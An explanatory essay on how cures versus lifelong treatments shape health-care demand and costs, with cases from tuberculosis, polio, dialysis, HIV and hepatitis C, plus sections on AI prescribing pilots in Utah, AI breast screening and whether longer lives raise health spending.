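How much medical care patients need depends on whether treatment rids them of a disease or keeps them alive with it, a distinction the American physician Lewis Thomas drew in a 1971 essay. He called treatments "halfway technology" if they compensate for the damage done by a disease that doctors cannot stop. A "definitive" treatment cures or prevents the disease, because scientists understand what causes it. For polio, the halfway treatment was the iron lung, a metal tank that used changes in air pressure to keep paralysed patients breathing, and the definitive treatment was the vaccine.

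Thomas thought that halfway treatments forced hospitals into costly expansion. Maxwell (1986) disputes this in *The Iron Lung* and quotes Thomas's claim that definitive treatments are almost always "relatively inexpensive, relatively simple, and relatively easy to deliver". Thomas (1986) replied in *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay, "The Iron Lung"* that he had mainly worried about the future cost of transplants, artificial hearts and dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed.

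The two kinds of treatment affect the number of patients differently because of simple arithmetic. Once numbers have settled:

patients in care = new patients per year × average years in care

Suppose 1,000 people a year develop a disease that kills them in six months.

| Treatment | New patients per year | Average years in care | Patients in care at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
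| Halfway treatment that adds decades of life | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Cure that takes three months | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Vaccine that prevents 90% of cases | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

More patients do not always need more beds. If the 500 dying patients spend half their time in hospital, they fill 250 beds. If the 20,000 long-term patients spend two days a year there, they fill about 110. A halfway treatment can therefore multiply the number of patients by 40 and still cut the number of beds they fill by more than half, though clinics will need many more staff.

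### Cures that emptied wards

Before effective drugs existed, people with tuberculosis spent months or years in sanatoria, hospitals that offered rest and sometimes surgery to collapse a diseased lung. The first useful drugs, streptomycin and PAS, came into use in the 1940s and worsened the shortage of beds. In the September 1952 article *A New Antituberculosis Drug?*, Anderson, who led the US Public Health Service's work on the disease, reported that the drugs prolonged hospital stays and led more patients to seek hospital care. Of the 250,000 Americans known to have active tuberculosis, only 105,000 were in hospital, and 40,000 of those at home had bacteria in their sputum. Anderson expected a better drug to add to the shortage unless it worked quickly.

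The better drug was isoniazid, which newspapers had announced that February. Combined with the older drugs, it cured most patients, and doctors gradually learned they could treat people at home. Beds began to empty within two years. In *Change in Tuberculosis Beds Occupied*, Glaser, Johnston and Trauger surveyed 595 American hospitals in 1954 and found that the number of occupied beds had fallen 6.7% in eight months, although part of the fall was seasonal. Thirty-one hospitals, most of them small, closed or gave up their tuberculosis units.

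The table compares the American survey with figures from Britain and Canada. The British figures come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1958), the record of Parliament, and from the Office of Health Economics' *Progress Against Tuberculosis* (1962). The Canadian figures come from two entries in a history of the disease, *San Age Peaks at 19000 beds* and *Sanatorium Beds Halved*.

| Country and measure | Beds at the start | Beds at the end | Fall |
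|---|---|---|---|
| United States, occupied tuberculosis beds in 595 hospitals | 86,530 (spring 1954) | 80,751 (autumn 1954) | 7% in eight months |
| England and Wales, beds set aside for tuberculosis | 35,293 (end of 1952) | 26,358 (end of 1957) | 25% in five years |
| England and Wales, occupied beds in chest departments | 29,000 (1952) | 14,000 (1960) | 52% in eight years |
| Canada, tuberculosis beds | 19,000 (1953) | About half as many (1963) | About 50% in ten years |

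The Office of Health Economics had a reason to praise drugs, since the drug industry's trade association founded it, but its bed counts come from the Ministry of Health. The Office also reports that 10,000 British patients were waiting for a tuberculosis bed in 1950 and fewer than 1,000 in 1955, so the health service no longer needed the extra wards it had planned. The Office estimates that unused beds saved £15 million a year in England and Wales.

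Patients needed less time in hospital, and each person cured stopped infecting others. New cases in England and Wales stayed at about 50,000 a year until 1952, then dropped to almost 20,000 by 1960.

Hospitals soon found other uses for much of the space. Canadian hospitals gave tuberculosis beds to patients with other illnesses, and the British minister promised to do the same, though he admitted the switch sometimes took time. In Switzerland, 19 public sanatoria changed use within ten years, and six of them became hotels.

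Health authorities' decisions also affected how fast beds emptied. *Tuberculosis sanatorium treatment at the advent of the chemotherapy era* found that First Nations patients in Canada stayed in sanatoria for 16.3 months on average, apparently for their whole course of drugs. Their stays grew longer as treatment became more effective, while Canada was starting to move tuberculosis care into patients' homes.

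Polio wards needed even more staff for each patient. During Copenhagen's 1952 epidemic, up to 70 people at a time needed help with breathing at a hospital that had only seven respirators. Maxwell describes how doctors made openings in patients' windpipes and helpers pumped air into their lungs by hand. Deaths from the form of polio that attacks the brainstem fell from over 80% to under 25%. But the work took so many people that the medical school suspended its courses and enlisted every student.

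Most survivors did not need a respirator for long. Of 500 respirator patients at a Los Angeles hospital, 14% died, 73% were breathing unaided within six months, and 13% still needed some help after two years. Maxwell estimates that a short-term patient cost about $2,500 to treat in the 1950s, while a long-term patient cost more than $12,000 a year. Five years of care for one long-term patient cost as much as treating 24 short-term patients.

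Mass vaccination against polio began in 1955. American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, and nearly all new admissions to respirators stopped. But the vaccine could not help people polio had already paralysed. In the early 1960s, Thomas visited some patients who had depended on respirators for ten years or more. The University of Virginia's *Return of the Iron Lung* cites an estimate that 40 survivors were still living in iron lungs in 2004.

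European polio units stayed open too, because their staff had learned to save people with head injuries, crushed chests and cardiac arrest. The units became models for modern intensive care, which uses a great deal of equipment and labour. The vaccine reduced the number of polio patients, but the skills doctors had gained treating them created demand elsewhere in the hospital.

Stomach ulcers are a less clear case than people often suppose. From the late 1970s, drugs that reduce stomach acid let most patients avoid surgery, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs. In 1982, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients' stomachs, and in 1994 an American expert panel recommended antibiotics to kill it. A one- or two-week course reduced the chance of another ulcer within a year from well over half to less than 10%.

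Planned ulcer operations had already fallen steeply by then, so most of the drop in surgical patients was due to the acid-reducing drugs, a halfway treatment. The antibiotics mainly spared patients years of tablets and relapses. US hospital admissions for ulcers fell from 71 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 57 in 2005. Aspirin and similar painkillers cause many of the remaining ulcers, and antibiotics cannot prevent those.

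### Patients who need treatment for life

Doctors first injected a patient with insulin in January 1922. Until then, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. About nine million people now live with the disease, and all of them need insulin every day.

Insulin fits Thomas's definition of a halfway treatment because it replaces a missing hormone without stopping the disease that destroys the cells that produce it. Yet patients inject it at home and spend few days in hospital. Maxwell lists it among the "so-called halfway" treatments that are good value, and argues that a treatment becomes expensive because of the diseases and patients doctors use it for. Insulin did create other work for hospitals by prolonging lives. Before 1922, few children with diabetes lived long enough to develop the kidney failure and blindness that the disease can cause after a decade or more.

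People with kidney failure need much more care. Dialysis patients typically spend about four hours connected to a machine, three times a week, until they receive a transplant or die. In the 1960s there were so few machines that some American hospitals had committees to choose who would live. Congress ended most of this rationing with a 1972 law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to almost everyone with kidney failure from July 1973.

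| | 1974 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans receiving treatment for kidney failure | About 16,000 | About 800,000 |
| Medicare's yearly spending on them | $229 million | About $50 billion |
| The same spending in 2021 dollars | About $1.3 billion | About $50 billion |

The 1974 figure counts people in the Medicare programme, while the 2021 figure includes some with other insurance. Even so, the number of patients grew about fiftyfold and spending after inflation about fortyfold, so a rising cost per patient does not explain the growth in spending. Doctors began to treat people who were much older and sicker than the first patients, and many of the newer patients had diabetes.

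Dialysis is the clearest support for the fear that survival creates lasting demand for health care, because each patient it saves needs hours of skilled attention every week. About 130,000 Americans now start treatment for kidney failure each year. They stay in care for an average of six years, so nearly 800,000 people are in treatment at any time. About 550,000 of them are on dialysis and the rest have transplants. If everyone on dialysis had three sessions a week, clinics would have to provide 86 million sessions a year.

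### HIV treatment in southern Africa

HIV drugs are also a lifelong treatment, because they stop the virus from multiplying but do not remove it from the body. They saved far more people than dialysis did, in countries with far fewer doctors.

Before treatment became widely available, HIV accounted for about half of all admissions to medical wards in South Africa's public hospitals, according to *HIV-Related Medical Admissions to a South African District Hospital Remain Frequent*. The government began to provide free treatment in 2004. *Offspring schooling associated with increased parental survival in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* reports that a 15-year-old in one badly affected part of the province could expect to live to 49 before then, and to 60.5 by 2011. *The burden of HIV mortality following the rollout of antiretroviral therapy*, which covers northern KwaZulu-Natal until 2014,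 reports total gains in life expectancy of 15.2 years for men and 17.2 for women.

Other places had similar results. In rural Malawi, Price, Glynn and colleagues (2016) found in *Sustained 10-year gain in adult life expectancy following antiretroviral therapy roll-out* that adult life expectancy rose by ten years. In *Antiretroviral therapy and population mortality*, Suthar and Bärnighausen (2017) write that South Africa as a whole regained most of the life expectancy it had lost during the epidemic, and that this coincided with treatment. *HIV diagnosis and treatment status in individuals dying from HIV* estimates that the drugs prevented 1.72 million adult deaths there between 2000 and 2014.

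Almost 5.1 million South African adults were taking HIV drugs by 2020. Hospitals could not have looked after so many people and did not need to. Lauren, Shumba and colleagues (2024), in *The fall—and rise—in hospital-based care for people with HIV*, used laboratory records from 9.6 million patients to track where they received care. The share treated in hospitals fell from about 60% in 2004 to 15% in 2017. Outside KwaZulu-Natal, whose early records were missing, the number of hospital patients peaked at 500,000 in 2010 and then settled at about 380,000. If the share had stayed at 60%, hospitals would have had about four times as many HIV patients in 2017.

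Patients also became less likely to be admitted to hospital. Lauren and colleagues had no admission records, so they counted someone as admitted if a hospital laboratory tested that person on two days in the same week. By this measure, the risk of admission in the two years after entering care was 47% lower for people who entered in 2012 than for those who entered in 2004. Earlier diagnosis and the move to clinics accounted for about half of this drop. Among people whose treatment was already working, the risk fell by 70% between 2004 and 2014.

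The risk then rose a little, and for people who entered care in 2015 it was 37% below its 2004 level. Patients in hospital after that date were healthier than earlier ones, so Lauren and colleagues suspect that doctors had room to admit people they would once have turned away. They call this explanation speculative. The risk did not fall among patients over 65, who may be going to hospital with diabetes, kidney disease and other illnesses of later life. Better HIV care had let many people live long enough to develop these illnesses.

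Nurses made it possible to move treatment out of hospitals. At first, patients had to go to hospitals and large clinics. In 2010, South Africa began to let nurses in local clinics start patients on the drugs and manage their care. From 2013, most people needed only one pill a day, which made the work easier. By 2015, 96% of the population lived within 10 km of a place that provided treatment. If South Africa had waited to train enough doctors, it would have treated far fewer people.

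The standard HIV pill has become cheap, costing poorer countries less than $50 per patient per year. An average hospital stay for HIV in South Africa cost more than $1,000 in 2013, as much as 20 years of pills. Nurses and laboratory tests add to the cost of treatment, however.

That smaller bill must be paid every year, and in many African countries the main payer has been PEPFAR, the HIV programme that the United States started in 2003. PEPFAR supported treatment for more than 20 million people worldwide in 2024. South Africa depended on it less than most and paid for about five-sixths of its HIV programme itself.

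In January 2025 the US government froze almost all foreign aid. It soon allowed much of the treatment to continue, but it cancelled many contracts for testing, prevention and support. About 8,000 South African health workers in American-funded jobs were out of work by mid-year. In the spring, the number of tests that show whether the drugs are working fell by up to a fifth in some groups of patients. UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV agency, projected about four million extra deaths worldwide by 2029 if PEPFAR's support ended permanently and nobody replaced it.

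That projection is a worst case, but it points to a risk of lifelong treatment that cures do not have. If a donor leaves, people already cured of tuberculosis stay cured unless they catch it again. When people stop taking HIV drugs, the virus usually returns within weeks, and they may later need the hospital beds that treatment had freed. The health system in southern Africa coped with the number of survivors by using cheaper staff and drugs, but it is vulnerable because millions of people need an uninterrupted supply of drugs for life.

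### Hepatitis C and the price of a cure

Thomas expected definitive treatments to be inexpensive, but the first good cure for hepatitis C was very expensive. The hepatitis C virus slowly scars the liver and in some people leads to liver failure or cancer after 20 or 30 years. In December 2013, American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a pill that, combined with other drugs, cures more than 90% of patients, usually in 12 weeks. Its maker, Gilead, set a list price of $84,000 for a 12-week course.

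About three million Americans had the infection. Treating them all at that price would have cost $252 billion, nearly as much as the country spent in a year on all prescription drugs from pharmacies. Many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, paid only for patients who already had serious liver scarring. In 2014, Medicaid spent more than $1 billion on the drug, before rebates, to treat fewer than one in 40 of its infected members.

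Insurers were more reluctant to pay for the cure because the savings come years later. Suppose a patient has a one-in-five chance of needing $400,000 of liver care in 20 years. A cure saves $80,000 on average, but at 3% interest that is worth only about $44,000 today, well below the cure's $84,000 price. By then the patient will probably have changed insurer, so a different company or the government will collect the saving. At $26,400, the price a rival drug reached in 2017, the cure saves money even after allowing for the delay.

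Egypt had one of the highest hepatitis C infection rates in the world. In 2014 it negotiated a price of about $900 per course of treatment, and Egyptian factories later made the drugs for under $100. The government tested nearly 50 million adults in 2018 and 2019 and has treated more than four million people. Egypt did this with far fewer doctors and less money per person than the United States has, so the main obstacle for American patients was the price.

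Hospitals benefited once people received the drugs. In 2014 and 2015, doctors added patients with liver failure from hepatitis C to the US transplant waiting list at a rate about a third lower than before 2011. The drugs strained budgets early on, but the strain eased as prices fell, and demand on liver wards will stay lower for decades. If expensive cures for several common diseases arrived in quick succession, they could strain budgets even more, even if each cure eventually reduced the need for care.

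### What AI could change in clinics

AI could add to the work of doctors and nurses by producing new treatments for them to deliver, or reduce it by taking over some of their tasks. In 2026, Utah began to test how far software could take over prescribing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first programme in January, in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians would check the system's output for the first 250 patients.

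The state medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI approve renewals alone in any later phase, because a refill request can help a doctor notice that a patient is getting worse.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives Doctronic's results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged about three in ten of the medical referrals too cautious. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the independent review the state has begun will be better evidence.

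None of this has yet been shown to save doctors' time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report from about three months into the pilot, reports no robust evidence of benefits because most measurements were due in later phases. After seven months, doctors were still checking every case.

In the second phase, doctors will check a 10% sample of the system's approvals. If the system keeps approving 72% of requests, doctors will see the 28% it refers and about 7% more from the sample, or 35% in all. That would cut their work on these renewals by almost two-thirds, provided each check takes no longer than an ordinary renewal. The reduction would be smaller if an easier service led people to make more requests.

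A second programme, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. The company hopes the programme will give dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer, but it has not measured whether it does, and mild acne takes up almost no hospital beds.

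The evidence from breast screening is firmer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 80,000 women there in 2023. AI sorted one group's scans by risk, and most of those scans then needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for that group than for the other and found at least as many cancers. Later results from the trial showed that they found 29% more. This means more biopsies and operations in the short term, though early treatment may spare some women longer care later.

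Software can take over some of what radiologists and prescribing doctors do because it consists of working with images and records. Much of the work in dialysis units and on wards for frail old people is physical. Nurses there connect patients to machines, dress wounds and help people out of bed, and neither the Utah systems nor the Swedish one reduces the hours this takes.

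## Do longer lives make health care more expensive?

Older people use more health care than younger ones. In 2017, average health care spending on Americans was about $14,000 at age 66, $21,000 at age 80 and $50,000 at 95 and over (Einav and Finkelstein, 2026, *Elderly Health and Longevity in The US*). The simplest way to forecast the cost of longer lives is to multiply today's average spending at each age by the number of people who will be that age in future.

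This usually gives too high a figure, because health care costs far more than usual in the last year of life. One reason 80-year-olds cost more than 66-year-olds is that more of them are about to die. If medicine lowers death rates at 80, fewer 80-year-olds will be in their last year, and the average cost at that age will fall.

Suppose that health care for an old person costs 12,000 a year, except in the last year of life, when it costs 60,000, and that 8% of old people die each year. Average spending per person is then 0.92 × 12,000 + 0.08 × 60,000 = 15,840 a year. If a new treatment adds five years to someone's life, a forecaster who uses this average will expect those years to cost 5 × 15,840 = 79,200. But the treatment only postpones the expensive last year, so the five added years cost 5 × 12,000 = 60,000, and the forecast is 32% too high.

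Even so, the extra 60,000 raises the total cost by 26%, from 228,000 for someone who dies after 15 years of retirement to 288,000 for someone who dies after 20. The longer life costs slightly less per year, at 14,400 instead of 15,200, but the country has a third more retired people to look after.

### How much depends on nearness to death?

The economist Victor Fuchs noticed this pattern in Medicare records in 1984, and Zweifel, Felder and Meiers made it famous in *Ageing of population and health care expenditure* (1999). They examined the spending of about 1,000 members of two Swiss health insurers in the two years before they died. Spending rose steeply as death approached, but the patients' age made no significant difference. The result was the same over the last five years of life. They called ageing a "red herring" that distracted attention from new technology, badly designed insurance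 and poor incentives for doctors and hospitals.

Everyone in the Swiss sample was dying, which limits what the result can prove. Breyer and Lorenz (2019), in *The “Red Herring” after 20 Years*, review the research that followed and argue that the Swiss finding undermines the conclusion drawn from it. Most people survive any given year, and survivors cost more as they get older. If dying patients cost the same at every age, nothing offsets that increase, and an older population will spend more per person. Several of the studies they reviewed found that people in their last three or four years of life account for only 12% to 16% of all health spending.

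Spending on treatment can also delay death, so it may affect how near a patient is to dying. Felder and colleagues allowed for this in 2010 and got similar results. When Zweifel's group added survivors to their data in 2004, they found that age did matter, though less than a simple comparison of age groups suggests.

The answer also depends on the type of care, because some costs rise mainly with age and others mainly as death approaches. In British hospitals, patients cost ten times as much in their last year of life as in the fifth year before death, but that last year cost only about 30% more at age 80 than at 65. In Italian primary care, which includes drugs, tests and visits to specialists, spending was five times as high at 80 as at 40, but only 30% higher than usual in the last year of life.

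Long-term care (help with daily life at home or in a nursing home) is the main exception to the Swiss finding. Researchers in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden all found that age or disability predicts the cost of this care better than nearness to death does. Someone with dementia can need help for many years before dying. In the United States, average spending on nursing homes rises from almost nothing at age 66 to about $3,000 a year at 80 and $30,000 at 95 and over.

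Spending at a given age can also change over time. Kallestrup‐Lamb, Marin and Søgaard (2026), in *Competing Demographic Drivers of Hospital Expenditures*, used hospital records for all Danes aged 30 and over from 2002 to 2017. Spending grew faster on older people than on younger ones, which accounted for about 60% of the total growth. Fewer people were close to death, which reduced the growth by 19%, but the rising cost of older patients' final years cancelled that saving.

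Longer lives may have contributed to this. A surgeon has more reason to replace the hip of an 80-year-old who will probably live another ten years than of one who will probably live three. Breyer and a different group of colleagues found evidence of this effect in German insurance data. In the Danish records, it cannot be separated from other causes, such as operations becoming safe enough for frailer patients.

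Forecasts of health spending can be too high if they ignore how close people are to death, but studies disagree about the size of the error. Stearns and Norton forecast what Medicare would spend in 2020 on a person from age 65 onwards. They got $117,000 when they ignored nearness to death and $102,000 when they included it. Since the figure for 1990 was about $53,000, ignoring it overstated the growth by almost a third. Researchers in Denmark found an even larger error, while some in Switzerland and the Netherlands found none.

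Ageing is still forecast to raise health spending when the costs of dying patients and survivors are counted separately. Breyer and Felder forecast that ageing would raise German health spending per person by 24% from 2002 to 2050 on the simple method, which doesn't separate the two groups. Separating them reduced the increase to 19.5%, and also assuming that people would stay healthy for longer reduced it to 14%. Part of the remaining increase comes from low birth rates rather than longer lives.

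### Do healthier people cost less over a lifetime?

Age and nearness to death predict spending largely because older people and people near death are more likely to be ill. In *Does Age or Life Expectancy Better Predict Health Care Expenditures?*, Shang and Goldman found that age added little to their predictions once they knew a person's life expectancy, and that life expectancy mattered less once they knew the person's health. Einav and Finkelstein grouped older Americans by how many of 12 everyday tasks, such as dressing, shopping and managing money, they found difficult. Among people with similar difficulties, spending hardly varied with age. Spending was much higher for those who struggled with eight or more tasks, mainly because many of them needed a nursing home.

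A healthy person might therefore cost no more over a lifetime than a sick one, despite living longer. James Lubitz and colleagues tested this in 2003 with Medicare survey data from the 1990s. They estimated how long 70-year-olds would live and what their care would cost until death, in 1998 dollars.

| Health at age 70 | Remaining years of life | Total health spending | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
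| No difficulty with everyday tasks | 14.3 | $136,000 | $9,500 |
| Difficulty with at least one basic task, such as bathing | 11.6 | $145,000 | $12,500 |

The healthier group lived 2.7 years longer and cost slightly less. Lubitz and colleagues, quoted in PNHP's *Health and longevity do not burden Medicare*, concluded that improving people's health before 65 might lengthen their lives "without increasing health expenditures". Nursing homes were again the exception. Their residents cost an average of $45,400 a year, more than three times as much as other severely disabled people, according to California Healthline's *Health Care for Increased Life Expectancy Not as Costly as Believed*.

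These figures compare people who were already healthy at 70 with people who were not. A treatment that moved someone into the healthy group would itself cost money, and might not bring all the other advantages of people who reach 70 in good health. A treatment that kept disabled people alive without making them healthier would add at least $12,500 in costs for each extra year. The cost of longer lives therefore depends heavily on how healthy people are in the added years.

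### Have the added years been healthy?

As deaths from heart disease were falling, three researchers made conflicting predictions about whether people would spend more of their lives ill. In 1977 the psychiatrist Ernest Gruenberg warned of an expansion of morbidity, meaning more years of illness. Antibiotics, for example, cured pneumonia that would once have killed people with dementia, so they lived with dementia for longer. In 1980 the physician James Fries predicted a compression of morbidity into fewer years. He thought people were approaching a natural limit to lifespan, while healthy habits such as exercising and not smoking could keep postponing illness. In 1982 the demographer Kenneth Manton took a middle view, that more people would have chronic diseases but in milder forms.

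Heart disease in the United States is a good test because it was the leading cause of death and deaths from it fell so much. Deaths from coronary disease, the kind that causes heart attacks, peaked in about 1968. Adjusted for age, the death rate from all heart disease fell by two-thirds, from 493 per 100,000 people in 1970 to 162 in 2019. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatment caused about 47% of the fall in coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000, and that healthier habits and lower blood pressure and cholesterol caused about 44%.

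At first, the evidence favoured Gruenberg. Eileen Crimmins and colleagues found that most of the years added to Americans' lives in the 1970s were lived with a disability. In the 1980s, however, most of the added years were free of disability. Manton's own surveys found that the share of Americans aged 65 and over with a lasting disability fell from about 26% in 1982 to 19% in 2004–05.

Einav and Finkelstein calculated how long a 66-year-old would live, and in what health, at the rates of illness and death in 1993 and in 2017. They then estimated the cost of health care over those remaining years, using the same relationship between health and spending for both dates so that new drugs and higher prices would not affect the comparison.

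| For a 66-year-old American | 1993 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining years of life | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Years with no difficulty in everyday tasks | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Health spending until death (2024 dollars) | $388,900 | $410,600 |

All the added years were healthy, and the time people spent with the most severe disabilities fell by 0.6 years, or about 30%. Lifetime health spending rose by only 6%, although remaining life expectancy rose by 14%. Spending on drugs increased by 18%, but spending on nursing homes fell by 5% and spending on home care by 18%. People needed slightly less long-term care over their lives, even though more of them reached their nineties.

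The 6% figure depends on what care cost in 2017. If spending had related to health as it did in 1993, lifetime spending would have fallen slightly. Either way, the change is much smaller than multiplying spending at each age by the number of survivors would suggest.

Better heart health is probably part of the reason. Michael Chernew, David Cutler and colleagues estimated in 2016 that improvements in heart disease and eyesight together accounted for 63% of the gain in disability-free years among older Americans between 1992 and 2008. Lower blood pressure can prevent disabling strokes as well as deaths. But treatment also saved people who later developed heart failure, so the fall in deaths added some years of illness too.

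The newest worldwide figures, however, show people losing more years to poor health than in 1990. In *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases*, Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy, which counts a year of illness as partly lost, depending on how severe the illness is. The gap widened from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, and appears to have widened in 203 of 204 countries and territories. The share of life lost to poor health rose from 13.6% to 14.5%.

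These figures also imply that world life expectancy rose by about nine years, roughly seven of them healthy and two not. Estimates of illness in many poorer countries rely heavily on modelling because surveys are scarce.

The United States had the widest gap, at 14.0 years, according to Healthcare & Protection's *High-income countries life expectancy gains not matched by healthy years*. This seems to contradict Einav and Finkelstein because the two studies measure different things. Back pain, depression, anxiety, hearing loss and falls are among the largest causes of the worldwide gap. A 70-year-old with a sore back and poor hearing who manages every daily task alone counts as fully healthy in Einav and Finkelstein's study but partly ill in Hay and colleagues' study. The gap also includes illness at younger ages, which longer lives cannot have caused.

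The American measure is the better guide to demand for long-term care, because people enter nursing homes when they can no longer manage daily tasks. The worldwide measure is more relevant to clinics, which treat back pain and depression. Longer lives may therefore increase demand for appointments and drugs more than demand for nursing homes.

Future gains in life expectancy might come with fewer years of poor health if medicine prevents the diseases whose harm keeps rising with age. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) divides 304 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm, then calculates how eliminating each group would change life expectancy. Eliminating the diseases that strike mainly in infancy would raise world life expectancy by 3.3 years. Eliminating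 those whose harm keeps rising with age, such as heart disease, dementia and type 2 diabetes, would raise it by 17.4 years and healthy life expectancy by 20.4, so people would spend three fewer years in poor health.

Ashwin and colleagues found that, of the groups of diseases they studied, only preventing the ageing-related ones would shorten the period of illness at the end of life. A child saved from measles will probably still develop heart disease or dementia in old age. Ageing-related diseases tend to disable people at the same ages as they kill them, so preventing them reduces both disability and death.

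The researchers call complete elimination unrealistic and do not estimate what it would cost. Their calculation also assumes that fewer people get these diseases. A treatment that kept dementia patients alive without slowing their decline would instead add years of illness and nursing care.

### What makes health spending grow?

Between 1990 and 2019, real Medicare spending per older person roughly quadrupled. The changes in health and survival that Einav and Finkelstein measured would have raised lifetime spending by only 6%, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

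In 1992 the economist Joseph Newhouse estimated how much of the rise in health spending could be explained by ageing, higher incomes, wider insurance and other known causes. They explained well under half, and he attributed most of the rest to new medical technology. But he estimated the effect of income from studies of households, which may understate it. An insured family's spending on care depends little on its own income, whereas a country that grows richer can build more hospitals and pay for newer treatments.

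*Income, Insurance, And Technology* (Smith, Newhouse and Freeland, 2009) corrected for this and lowered the estimate of technology's share to between 27% and 48% of growth since 1960. *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler, 2022) updated the estimates, and the table gives the middle of its range for each cause.

| Cause | Share of growth in US health spending per person, 1970–2019 |
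|---|---|
| Higher incomes | 39% |
| New technology | 38% |
| Ageing and other population changes | 9% |
| Medical prices rising faster than other prices | 8% |
| More generous insurance | 6% |

The figure for technology is still the growth that the other causes don't explain, so it may include other things. The figure for ageing already allows for nearness to death. Ageing accounts for a small share of growth over the whole period, but its share rose to almost 30% in 2009–19, partly because other causes weakened and partly because the large generation born after the Second World War reached old age. That generation is large because of high birth rates, so longer lives account for only part of the 30%.

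New technology also helps explain why spending and life expectancy rise together, since the same treatments can increase both. Cutler, Rosen and Vijan (2006) credited better treatment of heart attacks and other cardiovascular disease with 70% of the rise in American life expectancy since 1960, as California Healthline's *Higher Life Expectancy, Health Care Costs Correlate* reports. They also divided the growth in medical spending by the years of life gained, which for people aged 65 came to $121,000 per added year in the 1980s and $145,000 in the 1990s. Most of this money went to more intensive treatment, and only part of it to looking after people who would otherwise have died.

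Breyer and Lorenz warn against concluding that ageing is unimportant. A country can afford higher health spending if its income grows as fast, so only spending growth beyond income growth causes strain. Suppose health spending per person grows by 3% a year, including 0.5 percentage points from ageing, while income per person grows by 1.5%. Ageing then causes a sixth of the growth in spending but a third of the growth that income does not cover. Most rich countries will also age faster in the coming decades than they did in the late twentieth century.

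Official projections show health spending rising gradually. According to the OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025), its member countries, most of them rich, spent 9.3% of their national income on health in 2024. The OECD projects that public health spending will grow by an average of 1.5% of national income by 2045, largely because of new technology, higher expectations and ageing. According to its *Health expenditure*, public health spending is on course to grow by 2.6% a year, twice as fast as government revenue. Governments could not let that continue indefinitely without raising taxes, borrowing more or cutting other spending.

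American health spending is much higher, and government economists expect it to rise from 18.0% of the economy in 2024 to 20.6% in 2034, according to HealthExec's *CMS projection*. Spending grew by 7.3% in 2025, while the American Hospital Association reports that medical prices are rising by only about 2.5% a year. Most of the increase came from people using more care, and longer lives cannot explain a jump of that size in a single year.

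*The NHS and Not State Pensions to Blame for Looming Fiscal Crisis* (Bourne, 2026) reports that Britain's official forecaster projects health spending will rise from 8.3% of national income to 13.5% over 50 years if policy does not change. Because of that condition, the projection is more a warning about policy than a prediction.

### Would AI make care cheaper or create more of it?

AI could affect the two largest causes of growth in health spending, since it is a new technology and may make countries richer. Its effect on health budgets will depend on how much it changes the cost of each treatment and how many more treatments people receive.

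The case for lower costs starts with labour. A factory can pay higher wages without raising its prices if each worker produces more. Hospitals must offer wages that compete with the factory's, but a nurse cannot wash twice as many patients in an hour, so the cost of care rises. The economist William Baumol called this the cost disease. Smith and colleagues express the same idea in a formula that leaves aside changes in profit margins:

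growth in medical prices = growth in the cost of staff and supplies − growth in productivity

If staff and supplies become 3% more expensive each year and productivity grows by 0.5%, prices rise by 2.5% a year. If AI raised productivity growth to 3%, prices would stop rising. Smith and colleagues also found that technology added much less to spending after 2009, possibly because more of it saved money. They calculate that if this lasts, health spending will grow 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would. Their data end before modern AI, but the results suggest that new technology does not have to make health care more expensive.

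The physician Dhruv Khullar argues the opposite in an article described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor*. He compares medicine to coal in nineteenth-century England, where more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because engines became worth using in more places. Similarly, surgeons operated on many more cataracts and worn-out joints once the operations became quicker and safer. The United States has more radiologists than it did ten years ago, and their workloads are heavier, although many people expected AI to replace them first.

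Nitzan Anav, the doctor who wrote the Jerusalem Post column, welcomes this prospect. Software could continually check every patient's records for missed tests and early signs of disease, which doctors do not have time to do now. This would be a new service, and each warning could lead to more appointments, scans and prescriptions.

AI would raise total spending only if people used enough extra care to outweigh the fall in the cost of each treatment. If treatments became 30% cheaper, people would have to use at least 43% more of them. Patients don't respond nearly that strongly to lower prices. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American trial that began in the 1970s, a 10% fall in what patients paid led them to use only about 1% more care. At that rate, making treatments 30% cheaper would reduce total spending by about 27%.

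But the RAND researchers studied how patients respond to their own bills for existing treatments. AI may also create new treatments, and software may recommend care that patients would never have asked for. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists did far fewer readings but found more cancers to treat. The extra treatment may still be worth its price.

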